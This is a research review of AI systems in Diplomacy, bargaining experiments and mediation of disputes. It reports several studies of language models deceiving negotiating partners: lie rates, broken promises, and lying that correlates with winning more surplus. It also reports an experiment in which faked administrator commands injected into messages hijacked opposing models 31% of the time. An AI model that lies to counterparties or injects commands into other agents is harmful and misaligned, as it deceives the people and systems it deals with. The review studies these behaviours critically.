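A system might win at Diplomacy through good tactics alone, so winning doesn't show that it negotiates well. Meta had separately built Diplodocus for the version of the game without messages. An expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits Diplodocus with pushing that version's "skill ceiling", so AI could play very well without exchanging messages.

To find out how much Cicero's messages contributed, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Cicero won 20, which they take as strong evidence of superhuman strategy. However, copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had the same chance of winning, Cicero would be expected to win about 14 games, with about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Cicero was therefore probably the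 better player, but by a smaller margin than 20 wins in 24 games suggests.

They also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the messaging copies used full natural language, some could send only messages about game moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best of the language settings gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

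That is good evidence that Cicero didn't need meaningful messages to do well against itself. People may respond to messages differently, so the games with humans included a test of persuasion. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. A player counted as persuaded if someone suggested a move that was not in that plan and the player then made it. Human players followed 21.1% of such suggestions from other people and 10.9% of those from Cicero.

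Part of this gap may reflect distrust of machines. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew that AI was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. The experiment also did not have people play against Cicero both with and without its messages, which would have been the most direct comparison.

Communication does seem to matter when people play each other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from human games. Players who discussed specific moves or built rapport tended to gain more centres that game year, though the correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.20). This may be partly because other players have more reason to negotiate with someone who is doing well. Tactics probably explain most of Cicero's success, but its messages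 may have helped against people who didn't know they were talking to an AI.

### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

The Washington Post called Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery" (quoted in Wongkamjan et al.). Its developers say they made it "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Its design partly supports both descriptions.

When Cicero told another player its plans for the current turn, it based the message on the move it intended to make. But it could change its plan a minute later without having to tell the other player. It also withheld messages that would have revealed an attack. For later turns, a model that imitated people supplied the intended moves, so a promise about the next game year didn't reflect a plan of Cicero's own.

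Whether this is deception depends partly on the definition. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a broken commitment as deceptive even if the player simply changed their mind, because it leaves the listener with a false belief. By this measure, Cicero deceived people less often than they deceived each other. The researchers' software found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, since about half the cases the software flagged were false alarms. The software also missed betrayals of general promises, such as an agreement to form an alliance.

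The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of other people's. But they were very poor at spotting lies, and identified only five of the 45 messages in which people admitted lying to other people. They also lied more often to Cicero than to each other, in about 5% of messages compared with 2%.

Cicero was therefore probably more honest than its opponents about its immediate plans. But a player can still break a promise that was sincere when made, so this honesty would give only limited assurance to someone relying on an agreement.

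### General language models at the board

Cicero could play only Diplomacy. Its successors include *Richelieu* (2024), which improves through self-play, and *DipLLM* (2025), a fine-tuned language model that plays without exchanging messages. Both were built for the game, and their developers compared them with other programs, including Cicero.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to test language models on the game without special training. Its harness, the software through which the models play, turns the board into text, lists the legal moves, and records each model's relationships and private notes. Models exchange messages before giving orders. A model with 24 billion parameters can finish a game for about a dollar.

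In the main test, each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. The model playing France earned a point for each year it survived up to 1925, a point for each supply centre it held at the end, and, if it won, a point for each year remaining. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at 40.6. Google's small Gemma 3 model came last with 29.4, equivalent to surviving until 1925 with about four centres. Larger models generally did better, but the uncertainty ranges of the top six overlapped.

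The models still made many basic errors, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of their orders as invalid. Prompts also made a large difference. Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France when urged to attack, up from three.

Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models broke their promises over eight games each, using other language models as judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises, and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. Promises to support another player's unit were among those broken most often, at rates between 66% and 76%. Some of these cases may be mistakes, because the models had particular difficulty with support orders and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises.

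Another experiment tested whether a model playing Turkey could win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lying worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. Faking an administrator's command worked 31% of the time, but this tactic exploits a security flaw in the model receiving the messages and would not help anyone negotiate with people.

Work from 2026 adds little evidence about progress. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses an 8-billion-parameter model and saves useful procedures from past games, such as scouting a border to learn a neighbour's intentions. It beat four frontier models by an average of 25.1% on single-player games, but they claim only that it was competitive on multiplayer games. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated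 Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. Its results can't show how well the model would do against people, because every player was a copy of the same model.

The clearest advance since 2022 is therefore generality. Cicero needed a large archive of human games and a purpose-built planner, whereas ordinary language models could play the whole game by 2025. But they have not played against people in the harness, and most of the models Duffy and colleagues used are now much weaker than the best available. A current model might play better than Cicero. Entering one in a league like the one Cicero played in would be a simple way to find out, but no such result appears to be public.

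### What winning at Diplomacy measures

The number of supply centres is fixed, so one player's gain is eventually another's loss. Players cooperate because two of them can take territory from a third, and an alliance usually lasts only while both expect to benefit. The truce Cicero proposed to England would have benefited both sides, but Cicero suggested that England could then concentrate on Russia while France concentrated on Italy.

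Some of the skills used in Diplomacy are also useful for making peace. A mediator or foreign minister has to predict how others will react, propose something specific that they might accept, and judge whether they will keep their word. But a Diplomacy score doesn't show whether a player used these skills to settle a conflict or to arrange a betrayal. Training a model to maximise its score could therefore make it better at exploiting partners. This makes Diplomacy results weaker evidence of coordination skill than results from bargaining experiments in which researchers can add up what each side gained.

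Mukobi and colleagues proposed a more relevant variant, Welfare Diplomacy, in 2023. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), which uses the variant to test translation systems, describes how it differs from the standard game. Each year, players receive points equal to their supply centres minus their military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try to maximise their own points, so there is no single winner.

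Two neighbours with five centres and five units each would score nothing under these rules. If both cut down to two units, each would score three points a year. But a player who disarms alone risks invasion, so the players need an agreement that both can trust, as states do in arms control. An aggressive player who does well at standard Diplomacy might do badly here, because every unit kept for an attack lowers the player's score by a point a year.

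## Language models bargaining with people and with each other

Unlike a game of Diplomacy, most bargaining can end with both sides better off, so researchers can measure a deal's total value as well as how that value is divided. By 2026, the best language models had equalled or beaten trained business students in short exercises with known payoffs. Weaker models made bad deals, and several of the strong ones lied often.

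### Scoring a bargain

Suppose a company wants to hire an engineer, and they have to agree on her salary and whether she can work from home. Each side has a *fallback option*, the best it can do without a deal. Hers is another job offer, worth $100,000 a year to her. The company's is a second applicant, so it would pay the engineer at most $110,000 a year to work in the office. Working from home is worth $12,000 a year to her and would cost the company $4,000.

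The *zone of possible agreement* contains every deal that both sides prefer to their fallback options. It covers salaries between $100,000 and $110,000 for working in the office, and between $88,000 and $106,000 for working from home. Each side's *surplus* is what the deal is worth to it minus what its fallback option is worth.

| Deal | Her surplus | Company's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
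| Office, $105,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Office, $109,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Home, $97,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Home, $103,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 |

Letting her work from home *creates value*, because it is worth more to her than it costs the company. A higher salary only *claims value*, because every dollar she gains comes from the company. These aims conflict, because if she reveals how much she wants to work from home, the company can use that to push her salary down towards $88,000. If she hides it, they may settle on office work and waste $8,000 a year.

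Researchers can score both aims. If sᵢ is party i's surplus, P is the total, and P* is the largest total any deal could produce, then

efficiency = P / P*

party i's share = sᵢ / P

The office deal at $105,000 splits the surplus evenly, but its efficiency is only 10,000/18,000, or 0.56.

### Models against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises from negotiation courses at an American business school. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, each knowing only its own payoffs and fallback option. Software then calculates what the agreed terms are worth to each. The researchers collected 167 sessions involving students and over 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating with each other.

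Before the main comparison, the researchers tested whether models would walk away when no deal was possible. In one exercise, the buyer of a site insisted on complete freedom over its future use and the seller insisted on preserving its current use, so no price could satisfy both. Of the 232 models that ran reliably, 83 failed to walk away in at least one of six attempts. After further screening and some later additions, the main comparison included 13 models.

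The test of value creation had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times. In some runs, a scaffold made the model keep private notes on each side's offers and priorities and plan its next move before writing. Twenty-three pairs of students did the same exercise at the end of a negotiation course and averaged an efficiency of 0.874.

| Model | Efficiency, no scaffold | Deals in 20 | Efficiency, with scaffold | Deals in 20 |
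|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 | 0.970 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 20 | 0.948 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 19 | 0.941 | 18 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 19 | 0.962 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 18 | 0.895 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 | 0.903 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 20 | 0.860 | 12 |

Without the scaffold, three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With it, five did significantly better and none did significantly worse.

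A deal counts as verified when both copies record the same permitted terms, and these averages leave out negotiations that ended without one. If those negotiations count as zero, GPT-5's average without the scaffold drops to 0.912, still above the students'. The scaffold then appears to hurt Grok 3, lowering its average from 0.81 to 0.72, because Grok 3 found better deals with the scaffold but completed fewer of them. Some of the missing deals may have been agreed but recorded incorrectly, which would still be a serious failing in a negotiator.

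A model can be good at claiming value in a negotiation without being as good at creating it. Claude Opus 4.5 wasted a fifth of the available surplus when it negotiated with itself. In exercises with several issues against other models, it took 58.9% of the surplus on average, the largest share of any model without the scaffold.

GPT-5 also negotiated directly with students. It took 60.3% of the surplus in 68 negotiations over the price of a property, but it always played the buyer, so some of its lead may come from the role. Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to games in which models haggled with each other over the price of a contractor's work. It implies that one of two equally skilled models would take about 60% of the surplus because of its role. The property exercise may not have been tilted toward one side, but the results don't show whether it was.

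Students and GPT-5 negotiated over a job offer 40 times, each playing both roles equally often. The students took 53.8% of the surplus (95% interval 44.5% to 62.9%), which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. They had just been coached on how to trade one issue for another, and GPT-5 had the scaffold. GPT-5 therefore roughly matched trained students at claiming value. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, it also created more value than they did.

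### Why another study found rigid bargaining

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM Rationalis?* that language models bargain rigidly and that more capable models bargain no better. They had each of four OpenAI models negotiate a house sale with a copy of itself 100 times, and compared the results with data from human negotiators. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus.

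Part of the disagreement comes from the task, a house sale in which only the price is negotiated. Every price acceptable to both sides creates the same $10,000 of surplus, so a sale at $225,000 is as efficient as one at $230,000. The lower price shows weak selling, but the same model was also the buyer and got the best possible price. The buyers' opening offers clustered at $225,000, which Shah and colleagues see as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain. But the buyer prompts they print give $225,000 as the target price, so the models may have been following instructions.

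The scoring also treats human behaviour as the ideal. Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the price offered in turn x, d is the price the offers centre on, b is how far the negotiator moves, a is how quickly, and c is when. The rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns. It is roughly the share of the negotiation spent outside the period of rapid concessions. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72 in conversation, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer. Its offers centred on $225,000 and it typically bought at that price, so it can't have conceded much, although Shah and colleagues interpret its low score as a sign that it was too compliant.

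Their evidence on bargaining power is more convincing. They varied the alternatives and time pressure facing the buyer or seller, and the models often ignored the changes or responded in the wrong direction. When the prompts described the house and the buyer was in a strong position, o4-mini's median price was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. When both sides were weak, it was $225,000.

Model choice probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. Shah and colleagues tested only small models from one company, which is a poor test of whether better models negotiate better. Zhu and colleagues also tested o4-mini, at high reasoning effort. Its efficiency of 0.780 was significantly below the students', so the two studies agree about the one model they share. The models that beat people in PieArena were much stronger.

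Other researchers disagree about what a score should reward. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) scores models on how well their bargaining matches human preferences, as well as on how much money they get. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instead aims to identify which failures are the model's own, since a good result against another model may only mean that the opponent was weak. So far it covers only two-party price negotiations, and it lists human studies as a next step.

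### Honesty

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read the transcripts and count lies, defined as false statements of fact, such as an invented rival offer, a false limit on what the speaker could pay, or a made-up rule. GPT-5 could see each side's private instructions but not which models were negotiating. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.34, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.32. Grok 4 averaged only 0.11 and still negotiated competitively.

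Many models lied more when price was the only issue than when there were several. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0.23 to 0.50 lies per message, and o4-mini's rose from 0.06 to 0.47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price-only talks leave more room for bluffing because claims about costs, urgency and outside quotes are hard to check. Gemini 3 Pro lied less when price was the only issue, and its rate fell from 0.48 to 0.24.

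The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.755 with those of two human annotators on 96 transcripts, but eight AI judges agreed with each other only weakly. OpenAI's judges found about 0.06 more lies per message in OpenAI's models than other judges did, so the figure for GPT-5.2 may be somewhat too high.

In the house sale, Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7% of the time and people did so 3% of the time. The difference is small and covers only one kind of lie. Cicero had filters that kept its messages consistent with its plans, whereas these models had only their general training and the prompt.

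Across 3,270 deals in exercises with several issues, models that lied more than their opponents tended to take more of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of the gap in lie rates. Models that left a better impression than their opponents as partners for repeat business tended to take less, about 1.8 points for each standard deviation of the gap in impressions. The analysis controlled for which models were playing, but these are still correlations. If lying does cause the gain, training a model to maximise its share would make it less trustworthy.

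A friendlier manner may still increase the total value for both sides. Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. Shah and colleagues report that agents perceived as warm in this competition reached agreement more often and created more value when there were several issues to trade. A warm negotiator could therefore increase the total while getting less for its own side. The total would usually matter more for preventing a catastrophe, but the person choosing the negotiator may care mainly about their own share.

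An opponent can also attack the model itself through *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands in text that the model reads. The fake administrator commands in the Diplomacy experiments worked this way. A ministry that let an AI system negotiate for it would have to guard against prompt injection as well as ordinary lies.

### Bargaining among three players

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, describes a simple three-player bargaining game. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player privately values the other colours at between $0.10 and $1.00. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, moving it from the first to the second creates $0.70 of surplus. Players take turns proposing trades, and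 each makes three proposals.

The study compared 216 people, recruited online and paid according to their gains, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program. The program listed the values the other players might have, crossed off those that conflicted with the trades those players had accepted or rejected, and then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the three-colour version, people captured 59% of the largest possible surplus, GPT-4o captured about 62%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The purpose-built program captured between 74% and 80% across the versions of the game, so a model could match people and still miss a good deal of the possible surplus.

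GPT-4o reached its total differently from people. It proposed cautious trades that gave a lot to the other side, and other copies of it usually accepted. People proposed trades closer to an even split, and other people rejected them more often. Every group contained only one type of player, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if GPT-4o made such generous offers to people, who might take advantage of it.

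With a third player, a deal can also hurt someone outside it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which uses the same game to study AI advisers and delegates, points out that every trade between two players permanently changes which trades are open to the third. The group's total surplus can be high even when one player is left with nothing worth trading.

### Delay, bad contracts and the choice of model

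For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand to expect and the seller didn't, and they bargained over quantity and payment. Liang and Xu compared the models with a theoretical solution, not with human negotiators. In that solution, each side makes its best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs after each offer.

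The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution, and each extra round reduced the value of a deal. At a 15% reduction per round, for example, a deal made in the third round is worth 72% (0.85²) of the same deal made in the first. At the rates Liang and Xu used, delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus.

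That loss depends on an artificial cost of delay, which Liang and Xu describe as a stress test, not an estimate of what time is worth. Models can exchange three offers in seconds, so the assumption would be more realistic if a person had to approve each offer.

The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. The strongest models also captured more of the surplus than the weakest (98.9% against 91.0%), though they took slightly longer. This is further evidence that better models negotiate better.

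But more capable models did not reliably get a larger share. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's, and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When selling to other companies' models, Qwen's strongest model kept 27%, the smallest share of any seller. The split depended most on how patient the prompt told each side to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain.

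### Trades with real goods

Companies already use AI negotiators for real purchases. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses software from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, many more than its staff could economically handle. This shows that Walmart is willing to delegate low-stakes deals, but not how the software compares with a human buyer.

In Project Deal, a test run by Anthropic, Claude agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings without a person directing each exchange. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. If the same happened in higher-stakes talks, the side with the weaker model would have a good reason not to let the models negotiate. Liang and Xu's results suggest that this advantage is less predictable when the two sides use models from different developers.

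### What classroom exercises leave out

The strongest human baseline comes from students at one business school. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students, so the baseline may be reasonable for commercial deals, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do against an experienced diplomat. The newest model in PieArena dates from December 2025, and current models may be considerably better.

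Negotiators in these exercises know exactly what they want. PieArena gives each one a formula for the value of every possible deal, and the talks end after six rounds. A foreign minister has no such formula, and much of the work in international negotiations is finding out what one's own side would accept. Those negotiations can also last for years, during which governments and their priorities change.

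The negotiators in these exercises can also commit themselves without asking anyone else. A treaty may need a legislature's approval, so the zone of possible agreement depends on legislators who may later reject the terms. A good negotiator has to leave the other side enough surplus to win its own vote at home, which the exercises don't test.

PieArena also leaves out the problem of enforcing a deal. Its software awards the payoffs as soon as both sides agree, so neither can take the benefits and then break its promises. Welfare Diplomacy combines joint gains with the risk of betrayal, which makes it a closer test of arms-control bargaining than negotiating a job offer.

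## AI mediation between people who disagree

A mediator, unlike a negotiator, has no stake in the terms. Researchers have tested AI on two of a mediator's tasks: writing a statement that a group can endorse, and steering a live dispute towards a settlement. AI beat human writers at the first task in 2024, though those writers weren't professional mediators. The evidence on live disputes is weaker, and much of it comes from arguments between simulated people.

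### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question.

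1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that the group might endorse.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that the group will see.
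5. The members rank these statements themselves and privately criticise the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements. The members rank those too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule has to work even when some candidate statements are nearly identical. Suppose three of the five members like the same compromise, but the model has drafted it in three slightly different wordings. If only first choices counted, each wording might get one vote, and a statement that only two members like would win. Tessler and colleagues chose a ranked-choice rule that keeps near-copies from splitting the vote.

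The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. These mediators had no professional background in mediation, but they were trained to write group statements and received a generous bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

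This is a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators' statements, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after an adjustment for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view. The human mediators also had no critique round, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have revised their work.

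In three other sets of groups, members chose the machine's revised statement over its original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether members simply favoured whichever statement they saw last, Tessler and colleagues ran a further test in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

### Did it leave groups less divided?

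Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. After deliberation, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

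Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect by itself. In a control experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions without mediation, and their groups stayed as divided as before. But the benefit may come from the procedure and not from AI in particular, since in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

A mediator could also reduce division by pressuring the minority to give in. The machine's first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group, and its revised drafts gave them 0.36. Even so, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

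The closest thing to a field trial was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Groups again became less divided, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion in different groups shifted the same way. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly used no human mediators, so it could not retest the 56% result.

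### Objections to seeking consensus

Critics have mostly questioned the goal rather than the statistics. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three further criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because Habermas did not treat consensus as its purpose. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such technical solutions take the politics out of public decisions.

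Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this, arguing that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. A follow-up from the same project, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), adds that a statement could record where the group agrees and disagrees, which would give later votes or negotiations a clear agenda.

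That is a reasonable use for such a system, but its training rewards approval, which favors recording a disagreement only when doing so makes the statement more popular. The participants also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Two rival governments could both approve a paragraph on the dangers of an arms race and still disagree just as much about inspections.

The machine produces in seconds what took the human mediators several minutes. Tessler and colleagues think the method could in theory serve hundreds of people at once, but they tested it only on groups of up to five. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, argues that size is also limited by the participants' time, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however quickly the mediator works.

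AI mostly has a supporting role in practical dispute resolution. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes its use in online legal disputes for tasks such as analysing similar past cases and drafting joint agreements.

### Judging what a mediator would write

A mediator has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. In the early studies, models suggested interventions in written disputes, and other people judged the suggestions.

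For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues invented 50 disputes of four messages each, on matters such as noisy dogs and undelivered parcels. For each dispute, GPT-4o and a human each chose up to three types of intervention from a list of 13, such as encouraging the parties to share information or suggesting a break. Each also wrote a message based on the human's choice of types. The humans were co-authors with no training in mediation. Another untrained person then compared the results without knowing which came from GPT-4o.

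The study reports that the model's choice of intervention was as good as the human's or better in 62% of disputes. This figure includes ties. Evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, and rated the two about equal in nine. Counted the same way, the human's choice was as good or better in 56%. The model's advantage was much clearer for the messages, where evaluators preferred the model's in 60% of disputes and the human's in 16%.

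Some of that preference may be for tone. In one dispute, B refused to delete a picture of A from social media and mocked A for asking. The human mediator told B that keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that they both found funny, and the evaluator preferred this message. It is more neutral, but nobody knows whether it would have satisfied A, because the disputes ended with the mediator's message. Tan and colleagues also note that none of the human writers was a native English speaker, which may have favoured the model.

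*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used longer disputes between people playing roles, taken from *KODIS* (2025). In this collection, a buyer believes a seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, and the seller blames the buyer for misreading the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they must settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies. KODIS is available only for non-commercial use, partly because AI developed to resolve conflicts could be repurposed to create them.

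GPT-4 read 1,782 of these disputes one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from one to ten. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.2 in those that the parties settled. The researchers then asked novices recruited online to intervene in some of the same disputes. Another 106 people each compared one AI intervention with one from a novice, and 71 preferred the AI's. The disputes were already over, so this study also couldn't show whether the interventions would have worked.

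### Mediators in live disputes

Hale and colleagues next put novice mediators into 98 live disputes over the same jersey. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke up and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also checked how closely each novice's timing matched when GPT-4o would have intervened. In the half of disputes with the closer match, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

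Hale and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could mediate well. A simpler explanation is that some disputes were easier than others. In a calm dispute, neither a person nor a model has much reason to interrupt, so their timing tends to be similar, and calm disputes also tend to settle. The link between timing and impasses was also not statistically significant, though the link was significant when the researchers compared the mediators' reasons for speaking instead.

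*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested an AI that mediated disputes itself. Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people to play the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human novice, and some had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
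| Human novice | 50 | 58% |

The AI did best, but chance could easily have produced these differences. The 95% interval for the gap between the AI and the novices runs from about 30 percentage points in the AI's favour to 8 points in the novices'. It would take a much larger experiment to tell whether AI mediation prevents impasses.

There is better evidence that the AI calmed people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI spoke, but did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) and not at all for fear (0.03).

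The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices. In one message, it proposed that the buyer apologise and the seller remove the bad review and give store credit. Such trades can create value, like the engineer's deal to work from home. The AI's advantage in total value seemed to grow as the parties' priorities diverged, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

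### SoCRATES and simulated disputes

Because live experiments are expensive and real disputes are often confidential, some researchers have language models play the disputants. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) simulated hostile Reddit arguments this way in *From Moderation to Mediation*, and found that AI mediation made the simulated users less abusive but hardly less argumentative. In ProMediate, a 2025 test by Liu and colleagues, an AI mediator decided when and how to step into a negotiation. After each message, another model rated how much the parties agreed on each topic.

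In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring is unreliable because most messages concern only one or two topics. Their judge changes a topic's score only when the parties discuss it. Over the course of a dispute, its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.82, compared with 0.37 for ProMediate's method. The raters, whom Yun and colleagues call experts, were two graduate students supervised by a researcher trained in negotiation.

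To build the test, Yun and colleagues had an AI agent search the web for real disputes in eight fields, from consumer purchases to international relations. Another model turned each dispute into a scenario with invented names. In one, based on a hospital closure, the hospital's operator and a regulator disagreed over emergency care and staff protections. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 then argued each scenario three times without a mediator. The researchers kept 40 scenarios in which all three attempts ended in impasse.

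They ran every scenario under 15 conditions. One left it unchanged, and each of the others altered a single feature:

- three changed the disputants' strategy, making them competitive, avoidant or accommodating
- one added a third disputant
- one made the history of the dispute about five times longer
- three varied how easily the disputants became upset
- six gave them different combinations of American, Chinese and Korean cultural values

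The main measure is *consensus gain*, the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes. The judge rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5. The test converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. If S₀ is the final average without a mediator and S₁ is the average with one, then

consensus gain = 100 × (S₁ − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

Suppose four topics end with ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3 without a mediator, and 3, 3, 4 and 3 with one. S₀ is 0.375, S₁ is 0.5625, and the gain is 100 × 0.1875/0.625, or 30. The parties moved closer on three topics but did not fully agree on any.

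| Mediator | Average gain, all conditions | Gain, unchanged scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 20.4 | 35.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 19.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 40.3 |

The best mediator closed about a third of the gap on average, and the best result on the unchanged scenarios was over half of the gap. Selection may have inflated the higher figures, because Yun and colleagues chose these scenarios after they had failed three times, and some might have gone better on a fourth attempt even without help.

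The gains averaged 41.3 in consumer disputes and 22.2 in international ones, so results from disputes over a basketball jersey may overstate how well AI mediators would do in diplomacy. Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B intervened most often, at nearly a third of their opportunities, but had the two lowest average gains.

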